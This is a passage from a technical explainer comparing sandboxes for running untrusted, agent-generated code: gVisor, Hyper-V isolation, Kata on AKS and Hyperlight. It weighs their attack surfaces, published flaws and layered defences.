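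gVisor can also avoid most of the trade-off by mapping a read-only disk image in the EROFS format into the Sentry's memory. It can then read files from the image without any host file-system calls. A sandbox that gets all its files this way doesn't need a Gofer. For the spreadsheet script, Python could come from such an image, and the script's changes could go into an overlay in memory.

### Three ways to intercept a call

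gVisor's developers use the word "platform" for the part that intercepts system calls and keeps each program's memory separate. The signal method described above is systrap. The following comparison comes mainly from gVisor's *Platform Guide*.

| Platform | How it intercepts a call | Virtualisation hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Linux's debugging interface stops the program at each call | Not needed | No longer supported |
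| systrap | A seccomp filter turns each call into a signal | Not needed | Default since mid-2023 |
| KVM | The program runs in the processor's guest mode, with the Sentry as its kernel | Needed | Optional |

ptrace works almost anywhere, but switching between the program and the Sentry takes so long that programs with many system calls suffer. The developers expect to remove it eventually, so ptrace appears mostly in older descriptions of gVisor.

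KVM is generally fastest on a bare-metal server. On a rented virtual machine it needs nested virtualisation, and systrap is often faster there. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against nesting in production because of poor performance and past security problems. The two platforms also rely on different parts of the host's kernel, so choosing KVM exposes an operator to flaws in KVM, as running Firecracker does.

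Systrap lets gVisor run inside regular virtual machines, which matters to many operators. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) write that Tencent chose gVisor partly because it can run inside regular virtual machines, which they call significantly cheaper than using bare-metal servers for microVMs. They assume microVMs need bare metal, but microVMs can also run inside virtual machines that support nested virtualization.

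### The network stack

When the script fetches an exchange rate, its request for a connection goes to the Sentry. The Sentry's own network stack, netstack, tracks the connection, assembles the packets and writes them to a virtual network device that Docker or Kubernetes has set up for the container. The host's kernel then forwards them. The script therefore can't reach the host's code for managing sockets and TCP connections, a large part of what an ordinary container exposes.

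Operators can replace netstack with the host's network stack for speed, but gVisor's *Networking* warns that this weakens isolation. They can also disable outside networking, which would suit a script that only totals a spreadsheet. Programs in the sandbox can still connect to each other locally.

netstack doesn't decide which websites an agent may visit. That is the job of egress control, the rules on which outside addresses and services a sandbox may contact, and the operator has to supply it. An experimental option sends the sandbox's packets to a separate proxy program, which can filter them. It covers only the main network interface, though, and traffic on any other interface bypasses the proxy. An operator who relies on it should give the sandbox just one interface.

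### What doesn't run, or runs differently

A program can use a Linux feature in gVisor only if someone has written that feature for the Sentry. gVisor's *Applications* lists several gaps:

- io_uring is off by default and supports only basic operations when on. Most language runtimes detect this and use older calls.
- Programs can't mount a disk that uses a common format such as ext4. The host has to mount the disk and share its files.
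- Support for iptables, which sets firewall rules, is partial.
- Cgroups inside the sandbox measure memory and processor use but don't enforce limits. The host can cap the sandbox as a whole, but it can't stop one of the agent's programs from starving another.
- Programs can't use KVM, so an agent can't start a microVM of its own.
- Apart from NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, programs can use hardly any special hardware.

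The best evidence of how often an agent would run into these problems comes from Tencent, where Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases from ten sets of programming tasks under both runc and gVisor. At first, 86.78% passed under runc and 85.18% under gVisor. The engineers then tracked down the differences, had more than ten fixes accepted into gVisor, and raised its pass rate to 86.91%. gVisor's slight lead presumably comes from tests that pass or fail at random, since Linux is the standard it imitates.

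The final figure probably makes gVisor look slightly better than it is, because the engineers measured it on the same cases they had used to find what to fix. Two of the ten sets also contain 80% of the cases, so the figure hides some variation between sets. All 89 cases in terminal-bench2, a set of tasks that agents do in a terminal, passed under runc. Under gVisor, five failed before the fixes and two afterwards. A typical coding project now seems unlikely to fail because of gVisor, but a team with unusual software should still test it under gVisor.

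Some of the failures were plain bugs. tmux, which keeps terminal sessions open, used 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and almost none under runc, because gVisor's version of the `poll` call changed a value that Linux leaves alone. Syncthing, a file-synchronisation program, failed 16 tests because gVisor lacked `copy_file_range`, a call for copying data between files. Other programs looked for small information files under `/proc` or `/sys` that didn't exist. The engineers found these easy to fix.

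**Build tools** can fail under gVisor even without a bug in gVisor. An Android build with Gradle often couldn't delete a directory because another part of the build was still writing to it. It also failed in five of seven runs under runc, so the fault was in the build. Tan and colleagues argue that gVisor's slower system calls make such collisions more likely. Running Gradle's "clean" and "test" steps as separate commands solved the problem. CMake has a similar weakness when it copies files, so they suggest running fewer jobs in parallel. Maven's failures mostly came from downloads that timed out or that a server refused, so they recommend storing the packages in advance. They also advise trying a failed command under runc before blaming the sandbox, which is sensible because about 13% of the cases failed there too.

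**Databases.** gVisor's compatibility list marks recent versions of PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and Redis as compatible, though that doesn't guarantee that every feature works. Storage setup may be the bigger risk. Database files that need to outlast the sandbox belong in a folder mounted from the host, because the default overlay keeps changes from being written to the root file system. gVisor also has a faster "exclusive" setting for mounted folders, which assumes that nothing outside the sandbox changes the files. If an outside process changes them, the sandbox may use outdated data and corrupt the files.

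**Nested containers.** Coding agents often build and run containers. Docker works inside gVisor, but gVisor's instructions call for extra settings that depend on the Docker version. The sandbox needs permission to use raw network sockets for all supported versions and, from version 28, to write packets of any kind to the network. Docker's firewall rules have to be off, which breaks the usual way of opening a container's ports. Docker also needs broad administrative rights. The Sentry can grant these safely because they apply only to its imitation of Linux, not to the host.

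gVisor has only recently been able to run full Linux systems. In September 2026, its developers announced support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, and showed the GNOME desktop running in a sandbox. They still describe systemd support as experimental in gVisor's compatibility list.

### How a sandbox uses a GPU

Programs control an NVIDIA GPU by sending commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel, using a system call named `ioctl`. The Sentry forwards these commands through a component named nvproxy instead of imitating the driver. nvproxy copies each command from the program's memory, replaces any memory addresses and file descriptors with ones that work on the host, and makes the real `ioctl` call. Because the host's driver carries out the commands, programs run at close to normal speed on the GPU.

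To replace those values, nvproxy needs the exact layout of each command, which NVIDIA can change from one driver version to the next. It therefore accepts only driver versions that its developers have added. It also forwards only commands on a fixed list, which the developers compiled by running many GPU programs. By default it supports computing but not graphics or video, and an operator who turns those on gives the sandbox access to more of the driver.

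nvproxy is an exception to gVisor's general rule that the script's requests never go straight to the host. If the driver has a flaw in a command that nvproxy forwards, a program in the sandbox can reach it. If the flaw is in any other command, the Sentry's filter blocks the call. gVisor doesn't check the memory buffers that the card reads and writes directly. Nor does it separate programs that share a card, which gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original proposal, explicitly left to the driver and the hardware.

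Operators therefore have to install NVIDIA's security updates quickly, but they can use a new driver only if their version of gVisor supports it. The supported versions follow those that Google offers on its own Kubernetes service. Operators elsewhere may have to update gVisor before installing a driver fix, or wait until the developers add the new version. With passthrough to a virtual machine, the driver runs in the guest, so a flaw in it doesn't directly expose the host's kernel. However, the virtual machine usually takes over the whole card.

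### Is gVisor a virtual machine?

gVisor isn't a virtual machine in the usual sense, because it has no virtual hardware. There is no emulated disk or network card for a driver to control, and no copy of Linux to boot. The KVM platform makes this confusing, since it uses the same processor features as a virtual machine. Even there, gVisor uses those features only to intercept calls and separate memory, and the Sentry still deals with files and packets.

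Like a virtual machine, gVisor runs a second kernel that serves only one sandbox and handles the script's system calls. In both, a confined program on the host makes a limited set of requests on the script's behalf, and having root inside the sandbox does not give the script root on the host. Both also leave the processor shared, so the operator has to rely on the host's kernel and hardware to prevent leaks through it.

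An operator normally gives a virtual machine a set amount of memory, and the guest's kernel keeps copies of recently read files there, sometimes duplicating copies on the host. gVisor's Sentry leaves more of the memory management and file caching to the host, so a sandbox can use more memory when it's busy and return it when it's idle. Reading files can be slower as a result.

The other practical difference is compatibility. A microVM runs the real Linux kernel, so you can usually get a missing feature by choosing a different kernel build or adding a device. With gVisor, someone has to reimplement the feature in Go.

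## How does Hyper-V isolation work?

Firecracker and gVisor mainly run Linux programs, so the usual choice for an agent that has to work in Windows software is Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. It runs both Windows and Linux guests. The name usually covers both the hypervisor and the software that manages it, a pairing that the Linux kernel documentation compares to KVM and QEMU. A Hyper-V guest can be smaller than a Firecracker microVM or as large as a complete Windows desktop.

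### A hypervisor underneath Windows

An administrator sets up Hyper-V by installing Windows, turning on the Hyper-V feature and restarting. Petri's *Understanding the Architecture of the Hyper-V Hypervisor* explains that the hypervisor then runs beneath Windows, although it looks like a program running on Windows. Every other operating system on the machine also runs on top of the hypervisor.

Hyper-V runs each operating system in a partition, its unit of isolation. The installed Windows runs in the root partition, and guests run in child partitions. The hypervisor handles processors, memory and interrupts. It leaves disks and network cards to the root partition, which has direct access to them.

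An operating system makes a hypercall to request something from the hypervisor, much as a program makes a system call to a kernel. According to Microsoft's *Hyper-V Architecture*, the root partition uses hypercalls to create child partitions. A management service in the root partition starts a separate worker process for each virtual machine, which administrators can see under the name `vmwp`. As with KVM, the processor translates every guest address through a second set of page tables, which keeps guests out of each other's memory.

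Hyper-V differs from KVM mainly in where the hypervisor sits. KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel. Kulke's FOSDEM talk *introducing mshv accelerator in qemu* (2026) described Microsoft's hypervisor as a very thin layer, with the host's operating system running above it as a privileged guest. Kulke works on Azure but not on the hypervisor, and was repeating what colleagues had told him about its size.

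A thin hypervisor puts less code at the highest privilege level, but the guests still depend on the root partition, which has direct access to physical memory and runs their devices. An attacker who controls the root partition's kernel can normally see or change what the guests are doing, so operators have to patch its operating system as carefully as the hypervisor.

### One read from the disk

Hyper-V offers guests two types of device. Emulated devices, such as an old-fashioned disk controller and keyboard port, imitate real hardware, so an operating system can use them even if it has no built-in support for Hyper-V. Synthetic devices are faster but need special drivers, which both Windows and Linux include.

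Synthetic devices communicate through VMBus, a channel between partitions. The Linux kernel documentation describes it as a way of passing messages through memory that host and guest share, with signals to announce them. When the spreadsheet script reads its file in a Hyper-V guest, the request goes through these steps:

1. The script makes a system call, and the guest's kernel works out which blocks of the virtual disk hold the file.
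2. The guest's disk driver, a virtualisation service client, puts a request for those blocks in the shared memory and signals the root partition.
3. In the root partition, a virtualisation service provider picks up the request and reads the data from the virtual disk, which is usually a file on the host.
4. The provider transfers the data to the guest's memory and signals that it has finished.
5. The guest's kernel copies the bytes to the script.

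A request for an exchange rate takes a similar route. The guest's network driver passes packets over VMBus to a virtual switch in the root partition, which forwards them to the physical network card.

This resembles a read in Firecracker, where the guest also leaves requests in shared memory and the host never interprets the guest's file names. But Firecracker handles the request in an unprivileged process confined by the jailer and a strict seccomp filter. On a Windows host, the providers for disks and networks are drivers in the root partition's kernel. A serious flaw in one of them could directly give an attacker control of the host, whereas an attacker who takes over Firecracker still has to escape from its process.

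| | Firecracker on KVM | Hyper-V with a Windows host |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the hypervisor | In the host's Linux kernel | Underneath the host's operating system |
| Process for each guest | Firecracker | `vmwp` |
| Usual interface for disks and networks | virtio | VMBus |
| What handles a disk request | An unprivileged process | A driver in the root partition's kernel |
| Can run Windows guests | No | Yes |

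Azure's own servers differ from an ordinary Windows host because Microsoft is moving some virtualisation work off them and onto dedicated hardware (Uritsky, 2025, *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost*).

### Windows containers with their own kernel

Windows containers run in one of two modes. With process isolation, they share the host's kernel, as Linux containers do. Their namespaces also cover the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. With Hyper-V isolation, each container runs in its own virtual machine. Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* explains that both modes use the same container images and that an operator chooses between them with one Docker option.

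A Hyper-V-isolated container runs inside a utility virtual machine, which contains a cut-down Windows system with its own kernel. Xebia's *deep dive into windows server containers and docker* notes that this virtual machine hosts a single container. The container software starts the system along with the container, so operators don't install or manage it themselves.

Microsoft demonstrates the difference with a container that runs `ping`, a small network-testing program. With process isolation, `ping` has process ID 3964 inside the container, and the host's process list shows it with the same ID. With Hyper-V isolation, `ping` has ID 1732 inside the container, but a search on the host doesn't find it. For this container, the host's list shows only the virtual machine's `vmwp` process.

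A Hyper-V-isolated container connects to the virtual switch through a synthetic network adapter belonging to its virtual machine, while a process-isolated container uses a network adapter on the host, according to Microsoft's *Networking concepts for Windows containers*.

Hyper-V isolation also lets one host run containers built for several versions of Windows, because each container has its own kernel. A process-isolated container uses the host's kernel, so it may fail if it was built for a different version.

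Windows Server uses process isolation by default, while Windows 10 Pro and Enterprise use Hyper-V isolation. A developer could therefore test an agent's container on Windows 10, then run it on Windows Server with the same command and not notice that it no longer runs in a virtual machine. Setting the isolation mode explicitly is safer.

### Which mode Microsoft treats as a security boundary

Microsoft treats only Hyper-V isolation as a security boundary. Its container security guidance rules out process-isolated Windows containers and ordinary Linux containers for "hostile" multi-tenancy, which means sharing a machine with at least one untrusted workload. A service that runs model-written code probably meets that definition even if all its customers are honest, because one of their files could contain a prompt injection.

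This distinction affects how Microsoft handles escapes. Microsoft promises to fix escapes from either type of container, but its security response team handles only those that break a security boundary. Microsoft investigates an escape from a process-isolated container as a security problem if the process lacked administrator rights. If the process had those rights, Microsoft treats the escape as an ordinary bug and fixes it through normal updates, so an operator who gives an agent administrator rights in such a container may wait longer for a fix.

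For shared environments, Microsoft recommends running programs as ContainerUser, a restricted account, instead of ContainerAdministrator. This limits what a compromised program can do, particularly if the container has access to a host folder. But Microsoft says process isolation isn't a robust boundary even with the restricted account.

Microsoft has also followed this advice in its own web-hosting service, App Service. *Security for Windows containers using Hyper-V Isolation* (2020) describes how App Service ran customers' Windows containers with Hyper-V isolation. App Service also gave each customer a separate underlying virtual machine, so code in one customer's container would have had to break out of two virtual machines to reach another customer's container.

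### From one function to a whole desktop

The following guests all run on Microsoft's hypervisor, though Hyperlight can also use KVM.

| Guest | What it contains | Agent work it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperlight guest | One program and no general-purpose operating system | Running a short function |
| Utility virtual machine | Cut-down Windows and one container | Windows command-line tools |
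| Pod virtual machine on AKS | A Linux kernel and a group of containers | Programming and shell commands on Linux |
| Full virtual machine | A complete Windows or Linux system | Operating desktop programs |

An agent that clicks through a Windows spreadsheet program needs a full virtual machine, because Windows containers don't provide a desktop. Windows 365 for Agents gives agents cloud-hosted Windows PCs for this kind of work (Petri, *Ignite 2025*, 2025). Azure Container Apps Sandboxes are smaller, and each runs in a microVM (InfoQ, 2026).

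### Linux agents on Kubernetes

Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) is Microsoft's hosted version of Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called pods. The containers in a pod start together on one machine, called a node, and by default all pods on a node share its kernel. AKS's Pod Sandboxing feature uses Kata Containers to give each selected pod its own virtual machine. In February, Jiang (2026) reported in *Kata Containers Comes to Azure Kubernetes Services* that Microsoft had made the feature generally available.

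*Enabling Kata Containers on AKS*, a guide from Agent Sandbox (a Kubernetes project for running agents), describes a node that runs Azure Linux on Microsoft's hypervisor, with Cloud Hypervisor as the VMM. Linux runs in the root partition, where Microsoft's general description of Hyper-V puts Windows. Microsoft wrote a Linux driver that lets a VMM control the hypervisor through a device file, much as it would control KVM.

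An operator chooses Pod Sandboxing by adding one line, `runtimeClassName: kata-vm-isolation`, to a pod's definition. According to Microsoft, the node then starts a Kata helper program, or shim, instead of the usual one. The shim uses the VMM to create a virtual machine containing another program, the Kata agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. The Kata agent creates the pod's containers inside the virtual machine and starts the spreadsheet script or whatever else they run. When someone deletes the pod, the shim shuts down the virtual machine and returns its resources to the node.

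Device requests go to Cloud Hypervisor, an ordinary process on the node, so this setup is closer to Firecracker than to Hyper-V on Windows. Kulke explained that when a guest accesses an emulated device, Microsoft's hypervisor requires the VMM to decode and emulate the guest's instruction. This differs slightly from KVM, which usually does this work in the host's kernel. Microsoft's approach gives the VMM more work but keeps some complicated instruction-handling code out of the kernel.

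An operator can check the isolation by running `uname -r`, which prints the kernel version, inside the pod and on the node. The two versions should differ.

Sandboxed and ordinary pods can share a node, but this is risky if any ordinary pod runs untrusted code. That code uses the node's kernel directly, and the same kernel manages the sandboxed pods' virtual machines. An attacker who escaped from the ordinary pod could threaten every sandboxed pod on the node. Operators should sandbox every untrusted pod or keep ordinary pods on other nodes. Microsoft warns that customers who need strict separation between tenants must also consider storage and the Kubernetes control system, which Pod Sandboxing doesn't isolate.

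### Direct virtualisation and the cost of nesting

An AKS node is usually a rented virtual machine, so a sandboxed pod's virtual machine runs inside another one. Azure's hypervisor runs on the physical server, and a second copy of Microsoft's hypervisor runs inside the node. As of July 2026, Pod Sandboxing required an Azure machine type that supports nested virtualisation.

As with a nested microVM, exits involve both hypervisors. Microsoft's *Nested Virtualization* describes how the outer hypervisor has to emulate processor controls for the inner one. This extra work mainly slows guests that use disks and networks heavily.

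Direct virtualisation removes the inner hypervisor. A rented machine can have Azure's hypervisor create a new virtual machine from memory and processors the customer has already rented. Microsoft calls the new machine a child because the rented machine supplies its resources and controls it, but Azure's hypervisor runs both as guests side by side on the same physical server. When the script's virtual machine exits, control goes straight to Azure's hypervisor, which can handle the event or pass it to the rented machine.

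Linux developers call a rented machine with this ability an L1VH partition, where "L1" means the first level above the physical machine's hypervisor. Das Neves's 2025 Linux patch, *mshv*, describes it as very similar to a root partition because it can create and manage guests with the same driver. The main Linux kernel now includes the patch.

This also makes it easier to give an agent's virtual machine a GPU. Azure can assign the GPU to the rented machine, which can then assign it to a child virtual machine. In *Scaling Azure Compute for Performance*, Cozmei (2025) promises that GPUs and fast disks will run almost as fast as on a physical server, and that children running hostile code will be isolated. Cozmei works for Microsoft and gives no measurements, so it's hard to tell how much time customers would save.

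The security advantage is that Azure's own hypervisor separates the child VMs, and the customer doesn't have to maintain another one. But the customer's VMM still runs in the rented machine and handles many of the child VMs' devices. An attacker who escaped a child VM through a flaw in the VMM could reach the rented machine and, if they gained control of its kernel, the other child VMs.

Direct virtualisation was in limited preview in December 2025, and in early 2026 Kulke said he expected a public preview soon. He was adding support for Microsoft's hypervisor to QEMU so that customers could run guests with more unusual devices, but support for device passthrough and for moving a running guest between servers was still unfinished. He said demand for sandboxes was growing partly because coding agents produce so much untrusted code.

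### Hyperlight: a virtual machine for one function

Booting a Linux system is a lot of work if an agent only needs to add up a column of numbers. Hyperlight, an open-source library that Microsoft released in 2024, runs guests without an operating system. Each guest is a single program built specifically for Hyperlight. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Hyperlight* (2024), the guest gets a block of memory and a virtual processor, but no virtual devices.

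A developer builds Hyperlight into an application on the host. The application loads the guest program, chooses which of its own functions the guest may call, and then calls a function inside the guest. It can save the guest's state after this preparation to avoid repeating the work. A plain Hyperlight guest has no system calls, so it can't open the spreadsheet itself. The application has to pass in the figures or offer a function that reads them. Each function the application offers is part of the attack surface, and one that reads any file on the host, for example, would defeat the purpose of the sandbox.

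Hyperlight isn't tied to Hyper-V. Hyperlight's documentation lists support for Microsoft's hypervisor on Windows and Linux, and for KVM on Linux.

Microsoft reported in 2024 that creating a Hyperlight guest takes one to two milliseconds, compared with more than 120 for an optimised ordinary virtual machine. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary machine boots a system that can run many programs. A later Microsoft post gives a longer time for Hyperlight, in the low tens of milliseconds, which is still fast enough to create a new virtual machine for each function call and discard it afterwards.

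Most code that agents write expects an operating system, and Microsoft offers two ways to run more of it on Hyperlight. *Hyperlight Wasm* describes a guest that runs WebAssembly programs, so code that escapes the WebAssembly runtime is still inside a virtual machine. The second adds Nanvix, a very small kernel from Microsoft Research. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Nanvix* (2026) says that Nanvix provides more than 150 system calls and can run Python and JavaScript, and suggests AI-generated code as one use.

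With Nanvix, the spreadsheet script can open a file in the usual way. Nanvix receives the system call inside the virtual machine and forwards it to the host, where a program can allow, change or refuse it. An operator could give the script read access to one folder and no network access. The drawback is that the host must handle individual files and paths, as it does with gVisor.

The program that handles these requests can run in the same process as Hyperlight's VMM, in its own process, or in a separate virtual machine. Sharing a process is simplest, but an attacker who escapes from the guest is then inside the process that has access to files and networks. For untrusted code, a separate process or virtual machine seems worth the extra overhead.

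Nanvix still provides far fewer system calls than Linux. A Python script that totals sales by region may well run on it, but an agent that installs packages and compiles software is more likely to need a Linux guest.

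## How strong is each boundary?

MicroVMs are usually ranked as the strongest boundary, followed by gVisor and then ordinary containers. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) agrees that containers isolate code less well than microVMs, but adds that security also depends on how well the sandbox is built and what kind of attack it has to stop. "Strong" can mean that a sandbox exposes little host code, is written in a memory-safe language, forces an attacker to break several layers, or has few published flaws. A sandbox that is strong in one of these ways may not be strong in the others.

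### How much of the host's kernel does each sandbox use?

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, measured how much of the host kernel's code runs while a program works in a sandbox. They ran four small test programs for ten minutes each on plain Linux, in a Docker container, in gVisor and in Firecracker, all on the same type of server. One program calculated prime numbers, one sent data over a network, one repeatedly requested and released memory, and one worked with files. A coverage tool recorded which lines of the kernel's source code ran. To filter out background activity, they also recorded an idle machine and counted a line only if it ran more often with the test program than without it.

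| Setup | Host system calls allowed, out of about 350 | Kernel lines that ran at least once | Share of all 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux | All | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Container | All except 44 | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 11.31% |

gVisor ran slightly more kernel code than the container, even though it had only about a sixth as many system calls available. Interface size alone would have put it close to Firecracker and far below the container. Both gVisor and Firecracker also ran more kernel code than plain Linux.

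One reason is that a single system call can run a lot of kernel code. A program that writes to a file uses the kernel's file-system code whether or not the kernel offers 250 other calls that the program never makes. gVisor's Sentry handles system calls itself, but it still needs memory, files and a network from the host. In the network test, gVisor used about 19,000 lines of the host's networking code, compared with about 20,400 for the container and 12,400 for Firecracker. gVisor's network stack, netstack, had already assembled the packets, but the host's kernel still had to check and forward them.

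gVisor used much of this code less often. One function that maps memory ran more than a million times for the container in the memory test, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. The Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB blocks and divides it among the programs, so it makes fewer requests, but each request runs the same lines.

Firecracker ran none of the host's code for overlayfs, the Linux file system that combines a container's layers of files, because its guest's files are inside a disk image. But in the processor test it ran about 6,000 lines of KVM code, almost none of which the container used. gVisor ran about 3,500 of those lines because Anjali and colleagues used its KVM platform. The result would probably be different with systrap, which has since become gVisor's default platform.

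These figures measure the code that ordinary programs use, not the code an attacker could reach, so they don't show that gVisor is as weak as a container. A hostile script in a container can make any allowed system call with arguments of its choice, including calls that none of the four tests made. In gVisor, it would normally have to take over the Sentry before it could do this. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that small tests give only a hint about security. Their result does undermine the practice of measuring safety by the number of allowed system calls, since removing calls helps only if it keeps attackers away from code that is likely to contain flaws.

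*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that Firecracker called into the host's kernel more often than any other platform in the comparison, and that gVisor and Kata Containers also did so more often than ordinary containers. This conflicts with the earlier study, in which Firecracker used less kernel code than either gVisor or the container. By the 2021 paper's own account, its measure ignores additional layers of defence and attacks between tenants. Because the results conflict, neither study is a good basis for ranking Firecracker against gVisor.

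### What can hostile code reach?

The most detailed recent comparison is *AI Code Sandboxes*, a preprint by Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) that tested five sandbox products on one physical server. E2B's self-hosted version uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, Microsandbox uses libkrun, and Daytona used ordinary containers at the time. The fifth was gVisor itself.

One test ran a Python program 100 times, loading two data-analysis libraries each time, as the spreadsheet script might. The researchers recorded which system calls each sandbox's host process made, and separately read the limits set by its seccomp filter.

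| Sandbox | Host calls the filter allows | Different host calls observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | Filtered, but not counted | 8 |
| Firecracker (E2B) | 55 | 13 |
| libkrun (Microsandbox) | No filter | 25 |
| gVisor | 84 | 41 |
| Container (Daytona) | No filter | 62 |

Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call when the test program only printed text. The microVM's own kernel handles most of the extra work that a more demanding script requires, so such a script gives an attacker few extra ways to influence the host.

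The Firecracker and gVisor filters both allow more system calls than they did in 2020, when Anjali and colleagues counted 36 for Firecracker and 53 for gVisor. Part of gVisor's increase probably comes from directfs, which needs calls for opening files. Both filters are still much stricter than Docker's default. The Daytona result is worse than that default because Daytona started its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns the filter off, so the result is better evidence about that configuration than about containers in general.

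Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked for 14 kernel features that attackers have used in the past. A program in gVisor could reach five, compared with seven in E2B, 11 in Microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. In a microVM, a script that uses one of these features generally reaches the guest's kernel, while in a container it reaches the host's, so gVisor's lower count doesn't show that it isolates programs better than a microVM. The test is more useful for comparing gVisor with containers. They also found that Arrakis's default guest image lets ordinary programs use nested virtualisation, which operators should turn off if they don't need it.

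### How much do Rust and Go help?

Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are written in Rust, and gVisor is written in Go. Both languages prevent many memory errors, but not all. CVE-2026-5747, the flaw in Firecracker's PCI support, let a guest make Firecracker write outside the intended area of memory. CVE-2026-45782, a flaw in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk, involved memory that the program had already released. Rust is meant to prevent both kinds of error, but its checks don't fully apply to code that programmers mark as unsafe, and a VMM needs some of that code to work directly with a guest's memory.

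gVisor's recently published flaws are of a different kind, such as predictable random numbers and wrongly assigned permissions. This fits what one would expect of Go, although three flaws are too few to prove much. In every Linux-based sandbox, the host's kernel is still a large C program. A safe language makes the Sentry or the VMM harder to take over, but it doesn't fix the code underneath.

### How many layers have to fail?

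Unlike ordinary containers, gVisor and Firecracker are designed so that an attacker needs at least two flaws to escape. However, each also depends on some host code in which a single flaw could let an attacker through directly.

| Sandbox | Longer route to the host's kernel | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| Container | | Any suitable kernel flaw the script can reach |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | The host code that intercepts system calls |
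| Firecracker with its jailer | Firecracker, then the host's kernel | KVM |
| Hyper-V on a Windows host | The guest's worker process, then the root partition's kernel | The hypervisor, or a disk or network driver in the root partition |

The shorter route through gVisor probably involves less code than the one through Firecracker, because systrap relies on Linux's filtering and signals, while Firecracker relies on all of KVM's virtualisation work. But Agache and colleagues argue that virtualisation provides the better boundary, because it depends on hardware and comparatively simple software instead of a full operating-system interface. Both arguments are reasonable, and you can't tell which is right by counting layers.

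The number of layers also depends on the installation. In the default self-hosted version of E2B that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, Firecracker ran as root with all of Linux's special privileges. An attacker who took control of it would still be restricted by its seccomp filter, but not by the unprivileged account that Firecracker's jailer normally provides. Microsandbox applied none of the seven Linux restrictions the researchers checked for. gVisor applied four, but it needs these for its basic isolation, whereas a microVM uses them as backup. An operator can add most of the missing restrictions to the microVM products without changing their source code.

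### What do published flaws show?

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted flaws published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. They found two each for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, three for gVisor, four for runc and none for libkrun. The Linux kernel had about 3,500.

| Component | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's PCI support | Root in the guest could crash Firecracker or perhaps run code on the host | Version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1 |
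| Firecracker's jailer | A user on the host could overwrite other host files | Version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1 |
| Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk | A guest could escape to the host | Version 51.2 or 52.0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor's handling of a disk-image format | A guest could obtain data from the host | Version 50.1 or 51.0 |
| gVisor's network code (two flaws) | Outsiders could learn identifying details, such as a local address | Better random numbers, in releases from late 2023 |
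| gVisor's file permissions | A program could gain extra rights inside the sandbox | A release from March 2024 |
| runc's handling of mounted files (four flaws) | Code in a container could reach the host, in one case only to a limited extent | runc 1.3.3, included in Docker 29.0 |

The preprint classifies both Firecracker flaws as escapes, which seems too harsh for the jailer flaw. AWS describes an attacker who already has an account on the host and can write to the jailer's directories. Code in a guest couldn't exploit that flaw by itself. The PCI flaw did cross the boundary, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov know of no published attack that used it to take full control of a host.

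None of gVisor's three flaws allowed an escape. Its only published escape is a separate case from 2018, when a gap in its filter let a program rename files on the host. Of the 16 flaws ever published for runc, 13 allowed an escape. Many involved the brief period when runc sets up a container's files, and a separate kernel largely avoids this problem.

The counts don't measure quality directly, though. People find more flaws in software they examine closely, and libkrun's zero probably means few people have looked. The best public evidence of regular searching is continuous fuzzing, in which a program keeps feeding malformed input to the software. gVisor and Linux are both fuzzed this way, with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only confirm that they compile. Firecracker's public code includes no fuzzer, though AWS may well run one privately.

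Publication dates can also mislead, because gVisor's developers released fixes for four flaws between 165 and 458 days before anyone published the flaws. The early fixes protected operators who kept gVisor up to date, but flaws fixed this year may not appear in the record until next year.

KVM and Hyper-V are harder to judge. The preprint counts KVM's flaws as Linux flaws, and the two years it covers ended before SC Media reported the 16-year-old KVM flaw in July 2026. Until operators install the fix, they can reduce the risk by turning off nested virtualisation. Neither the preprint nor the study by Anjali and colleagues tested Hyper-V, so the case for it depends more on its design and on Microsoft's willingness to use it to isolate customers from each other than on independent measurement.

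Bug bounties add a little evidence. Google's kvmCTF rewards researchers who can break KVM's isolation, and Microsoft has a reward programme for Hyper-V. A large reward shows that the company considers an escape serious and expects it to take skilled work, but the company sets the amount, so the reward doesn't measure the work required. If nobody claims a reward, the target may be very hard to break, too few capable people may have tried, or someone may have found a flaw and not reported it. A successful claim proves that an attack was possible against one version and configuration, but doesn't show how many similar flaws remain.

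### Does the ranking hold?

Ordinary containers are the weakest boundary, but it is much less certain whether microVMs or gVisor are stronger. Firecracker allows fewer host calls than gVisor and used less kernel code in Anjali and colleagues' tests, even with KVM included. gVisor has the better public testing record, has had no published escape since 2018, and doesn't need KVM. A well-maintained Firecracker installation with the jailer is a sensible first choice for strangers' code, but a current gVisor installation may well be safer than a microVM whose VMM runs as root and hasn't been updated for a year.

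When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked, Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while 12 new releases came out. It lacked the fixes for both Cloud Hypervisor flaws in the table. E2B's default self-hosted version lacked the fix for Firecracker's PCI flaw at least 44 days after AWS released it, although that flaw matters only when PCI is enabled. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five products but included all the recent fixes for runc. Buyers should ask which version of the VMM or sandbox a product includes and how quickly the supplier updates it.

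### Leaks through a shared processor

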